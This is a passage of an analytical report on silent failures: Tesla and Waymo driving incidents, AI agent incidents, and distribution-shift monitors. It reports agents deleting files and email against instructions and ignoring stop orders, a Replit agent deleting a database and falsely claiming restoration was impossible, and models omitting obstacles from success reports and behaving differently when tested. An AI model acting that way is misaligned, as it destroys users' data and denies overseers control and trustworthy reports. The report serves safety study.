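Monitoring a vehicle's sensors can help guard against dangers they miss. A car with glare in its camera may fail to detect a vehicle ahead, but software could still detect the glare and warn the driver. Tesla built such a monitor, called a *degradation detection system*, when it began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone in mid-2021. The monitor is part of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes but requires a driver to supervise it.

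NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarizes an investigation that began in October 2024. The agency identified nine crashes, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust, that killed one person and injured another. In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect that common road conditions were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

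An alert just before a crash is little better than none. At 60 mph, a car covers 88 feet per second. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to understand the alert and brake travels 132 feet before the car begins to slow. An alert one second before impact therefore comes too late for the driver to brake, and the failure is still silent.

The monitor depends on the same cameras whose failure it is supposed to report. It also appears to be at least partly a trained classifier. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the monitor's training data contained, and how often the monitor gave correct and incorrect results. If the monitor is at least partly trained, Amodei and colleagues' warning about learned safety checks applies, and a rare kind of glare could cause both the monitor and the driving software to fail together.

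Tesla also has to balance missed warnings against false ones. A monitor that slowed the car or alerted the driver in every patch of sunlight would be annoying and could cause sudden braking, so Tesla has a legitimate reason to make it less sensitive. The agency has asked what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce such false detections, and what it gave up in return. It has also asked why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking at the road could easily miss a silent yellow message, even if the monitor works correctly.

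The driver can often see glare or fog, and Tesla maintains that the driver remains responsible. Its website says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But the same letter quotes statements from the company that suggest otherwise, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA thinks that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for intervening.

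Tesla defends the camera-only design. Musk has argued that radar can make a car less safe because the software has to choose between sensors that disagree. In April 2025 the company said that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If so, the cameras could handle some of the conditions in which the monitor failed. But as of March 2026, the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed this update or which cars had it.

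Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash of November 28, 2023, and one day after submitting its report on that crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them.

Nine crashes may also be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labeling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, but we can infer little about the failure rate from nine crashes without knowing how far those vehicles drove on FSD in poor visibility. The crashes show that the monitor can fail to warn when a warning is needed, but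 not how often this happens.

In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. In a letter of July 2, it gave Tesla until August 12 to answer, and the investigation was apparently still open in early December. The agency has not yet concluded that the system has a safety defect.

### Waymo's closed lanes and flooded road

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless fleet discussed here, and its cars carry several kinds of sensor. Three of its 2026 recalls concern hazards that were in plain view.

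On April 20, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car sensed the danger and at least partly recognized it, but gave it too little weight to stop. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy was to keep cars off faster roads where and when the risk of flooding was elevated, which does not depend on the car making a better choice when it reaches the water.

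The construction-zone failures were more numerous. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five more on April 19 failed to recognize ramp-closure signs and drove into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Better cone recognition would not have helped a car that had recognized the zone but given priority to another hazard. Waymo's new software was supposed to improve both recognition and priorities, and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone.

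These failures came in clusters, probably because every car runs much the same software. Most human drivers read a confusing closure correctly, and those who misread it do so in different ways. If one robotaxi misreads it, the next is likely to do the same until the company intervenes or the road changes. The shared software also means that a company can use a single early report to protect the whole fleet. In Phoenix, however, Waymo's safety committee began its reviews on April 20, nine days after the first car entered a construction zone and one day after the other five did.

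Waymo finished updating its driverless fleet on June 29, but similar failures followed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder, trying to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide.

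In November, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes. By the end of the month it had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways. The autumn incidents may have had different causes from those in spring, but they show that a fix based on known failures can miss similar cases. On the same day as the first recall, Waymo issued a second for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem it had already addressed with new software.

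Waymo says that none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. The incidents were not completely silent, because Waymo found out about them and acted. But by then the cars had already driven into construction zones, where they could have endangered workers.

### What a good average leaves open

Despite these incidents, Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that figure is even roughly right, replacing average human drivers with Waymo cars prevents many injuries.

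A crash rate measures how often harm occurs, but not how often the car detects that something has gone wrong. Suppose two fleets each injure ten people in 100 million miles. Cars in the first fleet detect every injury at once, stay still and call for help, while cars in the second never do. The two fleets have the same crash rate, but a person under a car in the second is in much greater danger.

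A rare fault can also go unnoticed when the average is good. Suppose a driverless fleet had 50 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 1,000, a reduction of 95%. If a new fault then causes 10 more serious crashes without triggering an alarm, the reduction is still 94%, and an analyst could easily attribute the change to chance. Failures that don't end in a crash don't affect the crash rate. If Waymo's cars had entered closed lanes and construction zones 240 times in 2026, instead of the 24 times reported, its crash rate would have been the same as long as the cars hit nothing.

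The average also reflects the mix of roads and weather the fleet drove in. If flooded roads make up one mile in 100,000, a car could fail on all of them and barely change the average. That average would then be a poor guide to how the cars will perform when the company expands to a wetter city, just as a test score from p0 is a poor guide to performance on p\*.

According to Koopman, Cruise's chief executive used this kind of argument to justify keeping the fleet on the road after the 2023 crash, calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointing to the company's overall driving and safety records. The event may well have been rare, but hundreds of cars had the same post-collision software, and any of them could have made the same maneuver with another person underneath.

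## How do software agents do damage and report success?

The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian because its software misclassified the collision and then carried out the response planned for the wrong type. Software agents can do damage in a similar way. An agent may follow a sensible plan that wrongly assumes the computer's files are in a certain state, and if each step appears to work, the agent reports success.

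### Where false beliefs enter the agent's loop

An agent works in a loop. The language model plans the next step and writes a command, such as one that creates a folder. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result, as text, to the model's *context*, which is everything the model reads before it writes the next command. The loop repeats until the model writes a final report instead of a command.

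The model has no other access to the computer. It can't look at a folder, only read text that implies the folder exists. An agent's *beliefs*, in this limited sense, are the statements about the world that its later commands rely on. These beliefs can become false in at least four ways.

An agent may mistake a failed command for a successful one. On Linux and macOS, the command that creates a folder normally prints nothing when it works. When it fails, it sends an error message through a separate channel and returns a nonzero *exit code*, a number used to indicate how a command ended. If the software that runs the command passes only the normal output to the model, the model receives empty text in both cases.

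An empty search result is also ambiguous, because it can mean that nothing matched or that the search failed. Suppose a company tells an agent to close every customer account that has no open orders. If the order database rejects the agent's expired password and the search tool returns an empty list, the agent will close accounts with open orders.

In both examples, two different states of the world produce the same text. No model, however capable, can tell them apart from that text alone, so the agent has to run another command to find out.

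An agent can also lose an instruction when the software around it shortens a long conversation to fit the model's context limit. If the user wrote "ask me before deleting anything" at the start, that sentence may disappear while the agent is still working.

Finally, an agent may treat an error message as data. An agent that summarizes news articles might receive a page containing only "Error 403: access denied" and write a summary about restricted access to news.

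The chance of an unnoticed failure grows with the length of a task. If each command has a 1% chance of failing without the agent noticing, and the failures are independent, a task of 50 commands has about a 40% chance of at least one such failure (1 − 0.99^50). The real risk of damage is lower because many failures soon cause a visible error that the agent can correct, though this is too late if the agent has already deleted or overwritten something.

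### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

On July 21, 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on the user's computer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), he asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder while working inside it, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.

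The command to create the folder failed, and the agent continued as if it had worked. If the destination of a Windows "move" command is an existing folder, Windows puts the file inside. If nothing with that name exists, Windows renames the file to the destination's name. The table applies Gupta's analysis to three made-up files and a folder called "project".

| Command | What the agent took to be true | What was on the disk |
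|---|---|---|
| Create the folder "project" | The folder exists | No such folder |
| Move a.txt to "project" | a.txt is in the folder | A file named "project" with the contents of a.txt |
| Move b.txt to "project" | a.txt and b.txt are in the folder | "project" now has the contents of b.txt; those of a.txt are gone |
| Move c.txt to "project" | All three files are in the folder | "project" now has the contents of c.txt; the other two are gone |
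| List the original folder | It is empty, so the move worked | One file survives out of three |

Only the first command failed. Every later command did what Windows is designed to do in that situation, so none returned an error, but each one after the first move destroyed a file.

According to Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, the agent checked the original folder, found no files there and declared this stage of the work complete. But that folder would be empty whether the files had arrived safely or overwritten one another. Listing the new folder would have exposed the problem, and doing so before the first move would have saved all the files. Gupta calls the missing step a "read-after-write" check, a kind of post-condition check, which a later section covers.

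Gupta found out when he could not find the new folder, too late to stop the damage. When he asked the agent to undo its work, it tried to recover the files from the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that an agent that is wrong about the state of the computer may be unable to repair the damage and could make it worse. He recommends recovery methods that don't depend on the agent, such as read-only backups and saved earlier versions of files.

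Another case from the same month supports this advice. An agent from the software company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database after he had told it not to change anything. It then told him that restoring the database was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data, which he would have lost if he had accepted the agent's report.

The evidence about Gemini CLI comes mainly from Gupta. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to his bug report and to what it calls a "purported" record of the session. The agent's apology, quoted by Slashdot, adds little because the agent wrote that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently" only after several searches for the files had failed, and "likely" suggests a guess. Google did not respond when the news site Mashable asked for comment. It remains unclear why the command failed, but the rest of the sequence doesn't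 depend on the reason.

### The inbox that was too large

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, described losing control of an agent that was sorting her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. She had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on what she called her toy inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting messages.

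In a post that Willison (2026) reprinted, Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction during *compaction*, in which software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the model can continue. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered this.

Whatever produces a summary must judge which details will matter later and leave out the rest. A summary such as "the user wants help clearing old email" would fairly describe Yue's request but omit the condition that made the request safe. After compaction, the agent can't tell from its context that anything is missing.

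Her earlier test could not have revealed the problem because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction, in which the software compresses the conversation. Suppose a model can read 200,000 tokens at once and an average email takes up 500. An inbox of 50 messages needs 25,000 tokens and never triggers compaction, while one of 5,000 equally ordinary messages needs 2.5 million and triggers it repeatedly. A user could repeat the small test a hundred times and get a perfect result every time.

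The deletions were visible, because the agent posted its commands in the chat, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times. It continued, and she had to run to the computer hosting it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds of emails were lost. Only the loss of the instruction was silent. A notice that the software had compressed the conversation, with the new summary attached, might have let her catch the omission before the first deletion.

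Yue diagnosed the cause herself. Her diagnosis fits the difference between the two inboxes, but the agent could also have kept the instruction and failed to follow it. Comparing the summary with the original conversation would show which happened. Compaction before 6:00 p.m. also can't explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop that she sent afterward. The software may have held her messages until the agent finished its current run.

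InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI released an experimental alternative to compaction for Codex along with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The agent can keep notes as it moves from one stretch of context to the next, and it can search the earlier stretches. This should make a lost instruction easier to recover, but only if something prompts the agent to search for it. Giving the agent permission to read email but not delete it would be safer, because that restriction doesn't depend on the model's memory.

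### One assistant over eight weeks

Gupta and Yue each described a single event. Wu recorded every silent failure that came to light in one personal assistant, also built on OpenClaw, between April 9 and June 2, 2026. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner through chat apps. The 22 incidents, introduced in the first section, amount to one every two and a half days. A person reading the output caught about 70% of them.

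Wu sorted the incidents by the way in which each error escaped notice.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the test computer | 1 | A text tool stopped at a malformed character and disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program expected three lines per item; the model sometimes left one out, which shifted all the later fields |
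| Software discarded the error or its cause | 5 | 67 automated checks ran no code at all and passed for months |
| A model or fallback program turned the failure into plausible content | 4 | A digest reported a "Hugging Face platform crisis" |
| Someone missed a step, or a diagnostic tool could not do its job | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The invented platform crisis, mentioned in the first section, began with a malformed character in text from the web. The character cut a request short, and the server replied with "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". A logging function then printed error messages on the channel meant for results, so the next program saved them as research findings. A model assigned to look for themes across these findings found many error codes and wrote an analysis of a platform in trouble. A three-character change sent the log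 messages to the error channel, which stopped them from being saved as findings.

Fixing only the malformed character would have left the assistant open to the next error. Wu makes this point about nearly all the incidents. Outside events will keep causing errors, but the faults that spread and hide those errors are in the system, so its engineers can remove those faults.

In another case, the software saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later, the owner asked an unrelated question about software design. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the owner to give a scheduling program access to the whole disk. Weeks later, the advice turned out to be relevant to a real fault elsewhere in the system, but this was a coincidence, since nothing in the model's context supported it.

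That real fault caused the longest silence, 60 days of failed backups to an external drive. macOS was denying scheduled programs access to the drive. It also blocked the diagnostic tools meant to find the cause, so they returned empty results, which the diagnosis recorded as normal. Six theories proved wrong before the cause was found in the macOS log. The tools now record a denial of access separately from an empty result.

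The agent finished a task, wrote "task complete" in a file named HEARTBEAT.md, and then gave no visible reply to its owner's messages for 13 hours. The agent's framework reserves that file name. If the file contains any text, the framework instructs the model to reply with a fixed code whenever nothing needs attention, and then removes the code from outgoing messages. The note therefore caused the agent's replies to be hidden, although every component was working as designed.

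Some false reports came from ordinary code rather than a language model. When the model failed to respond during a weekly review, a simple fallback program sent the owner leftover headings instead. The job's status file recorded that the model had done the work, because the program always wrote that. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

Wu also asked whether the system's automated audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have caught that incident. It would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. Checks added afterward would at least partly block a repeat of 13, but checks written in response to known failures give little protection against new kinds of failure.

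Instructions against inventing facts seem to have helped somewhat. Wu's team added them, along with labels showing how reliable each source was, to the job that had produced the made-up platform crisis. Suspicious patterns, such as long chains of cause and effect, then became 53–92% less common. The drop is evidence of more cautious writing, but it doesn't show how many false reports remained.

These figures describe one system with one owner, who Wu acknowledges may be unusually attentive. The owner and Claude classified the incidents without an independent check, and Claude also helped write the paper. Wu could count only failures that somebody discovered. The longest of these went unnoticed for 60 days, but undiscovered failures may have already lasted longer when the study ended. The incidents are good evidence that these mechanisms occur in practice, but the percentages may be very different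 in other systems.

### Repairs that pass their tests

A coding agent can also report success because the tests it has to pass don't cover the harm. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied this in 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini. The 150 Python tasks involved writing secure code or repairing known security flaws.

The experimenters checked each piece of code at four levels. Level 0 tests whether the code is valid Python, and level 1 whether it passes the available functional tests. At level 2, a standard tool looks for insecure patterns. Level 3 estimates how easily an attacker could exploit the code. A run was a candidate for silent failure if the code passed levels 0 and 1 but failed level 2 or level 3. It counted as one only after a person had reviewed the code and confirmed the flaw.

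In one task, the agent had to repair a program that built a system command from outside input, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but it left the dangerous call in place. The code passed its tests because they used only harmless inputs.

The score at level 3 is

R = Σ w + Σ b·c·t + 10δ − min(2n, 10)

The weight of each source of outside input is w, and the weight of each dangerous operation is b. The factor c is 1.5 if outside input and a dangerous operation occur in the same patch, and 1 otherwise. The factor t is 1.3 if the operation matches the flaw that the agent was supposed to repair, and 1 otherwise. The term δ is 1 if the original flaw is still present, and n is the number of kinds of safe practice in the code. A run that scores 15 or more is a candidate.

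If the input in the example came from a web request (w = 4) and ran as a system command (b = 10), and the length limit counted as one safe practice, the score would be 4 + 10 × 1.5 × 1.3 + 10 − 2 = 31.5. With all five kinds of safe practice, it would still be 23.5, so an agent could not escape detection by adding safe practices around the flaw.

Bai and colleagues confirmed 170 silent failures, or 16.5% of the runs. The agent left out a necessary protection in 48.2% of these failures, introduced a new flaw in 30.6%, and added a protection that was too weak in 21.2%. Similar insecure solutions appeared in different frameworks, which could be due to the shared model, the prompts or the tasks.

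Some frameworks assign a second copy of the model to review the first one's work. These reviewers did not stop the confirmed failures, but this is weak evidence of how useful they are in general, because a run in which the reviewer caught a flaw and the agent corrected it would not be among the 170 confirmed failures. A fair test would compare the same framework with and without its reviewer.

The 16.5% figure is not an estimate of the failure rate of today's agents, because it comes from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on tasks chosen for their connection to security. The rate could also be too low even for these runs, since people reviewed only code that the automated checks had flagged. "Silent" has a narrower meaning here than in the other cases, because the flaws escaped functional tests in an experiment and harmed no users. But if a company released code as soon as it passed such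 tests, nothing would warn anyone about the flaws before the code went live.

### Obstacles missing from the final report

In the Gemini CLI case, the agent's report of success matched its false belief about the files. A report can also be misleading when the agent has correctly registered a problem. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a budget from three spreadsheets, and one of them is missing. The agent gets a clear error message, completes the budget from the other two and reports that the update is done. The user reads only the report, so they don't see the error in the log.

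OpenAI tested for this behavior in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behavior, which it calls "blocker deception".

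A model that takes fewer improper actions is safer in one respect, but users who rely on its reports may get less warning when something does go wrong. GPT-5.2's results on missing images and on ordinary ChatGPT traffic were similarly mixed.

Success reports are hard to use even if an agent leaves out its failures fairly rarely. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle it can't overcome in 100 of 1,000 tasks and doesn't report it in 20 of those 100. The user receives 920 reports of success, 20 of them false. The false reports look the same as the true ones, so the user would have to inspect the work or the logs to find them.

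OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the models can often report an obstacle when instructed to, and adding instructions takes little work. But an instruction works only while it is in the model's context, as Yue's account illustrates. Companies that run the models in their own software may also need to write and test similar instructions.

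*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early testers complained that the models ended tasks too early and got stuck in unproductive loops. OpenAI believes some of these testers missed improvements made shortly before release, so the complaints may partly describe an older version.

The tests may understate the problem in ordinary use. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz (2026), who notes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects it to make test results increasingly misleading. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when its context looks like a test, it will omit them more often in real work, where the user usually has no list of obstacles to check the report against.

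## Can a monitor tell from the inputs that conditions have changed?

An agent's report of success comes from the same model that may have made the mistake. A separate monitor can instead compare the inputs with the training data, without using the agent's report or the correct answers. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), for example, applies such monitors to vision-based aircraft landing.

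Judging one input is a different task from judging a batch. A hospital might want to catch a single out-of-distribution X-ray before the model acts on it, or to find out whether this month's X-rays as a whole differ from the training data. One strange X-ray is weak evidence of a shift, because rare cases occur in any distribution. A batch can also shift while every X-ray in it looks familiar, for example if the share of elderly patients rises from 20% to 60%.

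A shift is often easier to detect in a batch of inputs than in a single one, because weak evidence adds up. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor for AI on small devices, flagged 1.03% of familiar images and only 13.6% of photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the model's training data. Suppose an alarm goes off when the monitor flags at least 6 of the latest 100 images. If the flags are independent, the alarm would go off for fewer than one in 1,000 batches of familiar images and miss only about one in 200 batches of house numbers.

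### Testing a batch

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Here, one set is a reference sample from the training source and the other is recent live inputs.

The monitor first reduces each input to a few numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and comparing samples on that many numbers at once usually takes a lot of data. One option is to run the deployed classifier on each photograph and keep only its ten class probabilities.

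The monitor then compares the two samples on each of the ten numbers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative shares:

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

F_p(z) is the share of reference inputs with a value of at most z, and F_q(z) is the same share for live inputs. Suppose the probability of "cat" is at most 0.5 for 90% of the reference images but only 70% of the live ones. If the gap is no larger at any other value, Z is 0.2. If nothing has changed and each sample has n images, the chance of a gap at least this large, called the *p-value*, is roughly 2·exp(−nZ²), which is 0.037 for n = 100.

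Operators set the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%. A single test would raise an alarm here because the p-value of 0.037 is below 0.05. But ten independent tests at 5% each would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). The *Bonferroni correction* divides the rate by the number of tests, so with ten tests a p-value must be below 0.005 to raise an alarm. The gap of 0.2 no longer raises one with 100 images per sample, but it would with 200, because the p-value would be about 0.0007.

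Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several versions of this procedure on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. They changed the live data by adding noise to the images, by rotating, moving and enlarging them, by removing images of one class, or by making small changes designed to fool the classifier. These changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. They ran each test on 10 to 10,000 live images, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

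The best method overall was the one described above, which applies a corrected test to each of the classifier's own probabilities. It is convenient for operators, who already have the classifier. It detected 19% of the shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. A *domain classifier*, a network trained to distinguish reference images from live ones, detected only 1% of the shifts from 10 images but 67% from 10,000.

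The strength of the shift mattered as much as the number of images. The table gives the share of shifts that the best method detected.

| Strength of shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

With the weakest noise, the method detected only 10% of the shifts, even with 10,000 images. If there is no alarm, an operator with enough data can therefore rule out a large shift but not a small one.

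Reducing the inputs to a few numbers can also hide a shift entirely, if the inputs change but those numbers stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues speculate that this is exceedingly unlikely unless an adversary arranges it, but shortcut learning suggests it could also happen without one. A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows would give dogs on a pasture the same probabilities as cows, so a test on those probabilities would not detect that dogs had replaced the cows.

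### When data arrive one at a time

A robot can't wait for 10,000 images, and repeating a two-sample test makes false alarms accumulate. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a daily test would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed.

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, designed a test that can run after every *episode*, such as one trip by an aircraft along a runway. The monitor pairs an image from the latest episode with a randomly chosen older image that it has held back. A small neural network predicts which is newer. If conditions have not changed, the prediction is right half the time, no matter how good the network is. The network then trains on the new image too, so it can learn what distinguishes recent conditions from earlier ones.

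The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After n guesses, S_n of them correct, the score is

M_n = exp(S_n) / (0.5 + 0.5e)^n

Each correct guess multiplies the score by about 1.46 and each wrong one by about 0.54. These factors average 1, so without a shift the expected score stays at 1. A process with this property is a *martingale*, and Doob's inequality implies that an alarm set at a score of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off without a shift, however many episodes the deployment includes.

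Thirteen correct guesses in a row are enough to trigger the alarm. Luo and colleagues tested the monitor in a flight simulator. The simulated aircraft's vision system had been trained only on clear mornings, and the aircraft ran off the runway when day turned to night. The monitor's own network was trained on morning and afternoon images, then received evening images in chronological order. The alarm went off in all 100 trials, after an average of 14.5 evening images. An earlier online method took 161 images on average and missed the shift in 34 trials. In 300 trials without a shift, the new method raised two false alarms.

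The experimenters also tested a robot that floats on a smooth table and uses a camera to approach a docking target. They covered a little more of the target with white strips after each episode. The alarm went off at episode 21, and the robot first failed to reach the target at episode 30.

However, the formula can miss subtle shifts, because the score tends to grow only if the network guesses correctly more than about 62% of the time. If the network is right only 60% of the time, the score drifts toward zero and the alarm will probably never go off. Designers could choose smaller multipliers to detect subtle shifts, but large shifts would then take longer to detect.

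The guarantee also depends on having separate episodes. Thirty images from one trip resemble one another, so they don't count as thirty independent pieces of evidence. Luo and colleagues intend the method for conditions that worsen gradually over many episodes, such as fading light or an aging sensor. It isn't meant for a sudden event within one episode, so it could not have warned the Cruise car about the pedestrian underneath it. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes FAIL-Detect, a method for detecting trouble within an episode that needs no examples of failures. It learns signals that correlate with failure and compares them with thresholds that change during the task.

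### Scoring a single input

A detector for single inputs scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. Researchers usually judge detectors by the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

The simplest score is the model's confidence, the largest softmax probability, but it often stays high on unfamiliar inputs for the reasons given earlier. *SABRE* (2026) lists several refinements, including the *energy score*, which is based on the logarithm of Σ exp(f_k(x)), where f_k(x) is the score for class k. This logarithm reflects the overall level of the class scores, which the softmax discards. In the earlier example of cats, dogs and horses, scores of 2, 0 and 0 and scores of −98, −100 and −100 both gave a confidence of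 79%. The logarithm is 2.2 for the first set and −97.8 for the second, so a detector could flag the truck that produced the second set.

Other detectors measure distance. They use the network's internal *features*, typically the numbers in the last layer before the class scores, and check how far an input's features are from those of the training data. The *Mahalanobis distance* is a common choice:

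d²(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the list of features for input x, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features normally vary. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and an input differs from the class average by 5 on both. The first difference adds 25 to d² and the second only 0.25, because a difference of 5 is normal for the second feature.

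A detector can also use *likelihood*. Developers train a generative model, which learns how probable different inputs are, and flag any input to which it assigns a low probability density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) shows that this method can fail badly. The paper trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46, while house numbers, which the model had never seen, averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference comes to about 3,300 bits, so the model typically assigned the house numbers a density around 2^3300 times higher than the photographs.

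The whole distribution of house numbers was shifted toward higher likelihood, so outliers did not cause this result. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. It did not occur when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs.

A biased coin helps explain how an unfamiliar input can have a high likelihood. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. Yet that sequence is not typical, and anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin, because nearly all real sequences contain about 600 heads. Nalisnick and colleagues studied one simplified type of model and traced the high likelihood of unfamiliar inputs partly to the variance of the data, which is consistent with this explanation.

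In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend a version of the approach that uses a ratio of two likelihoods. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar increases with p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x | familiar). A still higher density under the distribution of unfamiliar data can therefore outweigh a high density under the training distribution. But computing the ratio requires a model of the unfamiliar data, and developers usually don't know what those data will look like.

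### Confident errors in medical images

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) directly tests whether a score can identify the images that a model gets wrong, which is the important question for a hospital. It defines a silent failure as a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. This definition is narrower than this report's because it does not consider whether a person could find the error by other means.

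The experimenters used skin photographs, chest X-rays, lung scans and microscope images of cells, and tested models under three types of shift. The first was image corruption by blur, noise or changes in brightness, the second was images from clinics or laboratory batches that were absent from training, and the third was unfamiliar variants of a disease. To compare the scores, they removed the least confident cases one by one, calculated the error rate of the remaining cases after each removal, and averaged these rates. A low average means that the classifier makes few errors, or that most of its errors have low confidence.

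None of the methods tested beat the softmax baseline across all the shifts. The best method overall runs the network several times with random parts switched off and averages the softmax outputs. It matched or beat the baseline in 12 of the 13 settings and was slightly worse on corrupted microscope images. Its improvements were small. For chest X-rays from a new source, the average error fell from 23.1% to 22.1%. For unfamiliar types of skin lesion, it stayed at 49.3%, compared with 0.5% for familiar ones.

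Some methods helped with one shift but did harm with a very similar one. Averaging several runs improved the scores on brightened X-rays but worsened them on darkened ones. Another method was the best on new images from one skin clinic but did poorly on images from another. A hospital that validates a score on images from one new clinic therefore cannot assume that it will work at the next.

The benchmark did not include distance-based scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, note that scores based on internal features perform best on OpenMIBOOD, another medical benchmark. But OpenMIBOOD tests how well scores detect unfamiliar images, and a score that does this well may still miss errors on familiar ones.

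### What a detector cannot learn from familiar data

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extending their 2022 conference paper) examines whether better methods could overcome these limits. An algorithm trains only on familiar data and must then recognize unfamiliar data. This task is *learnable* for a given set of possible situations if, as the training data grow, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

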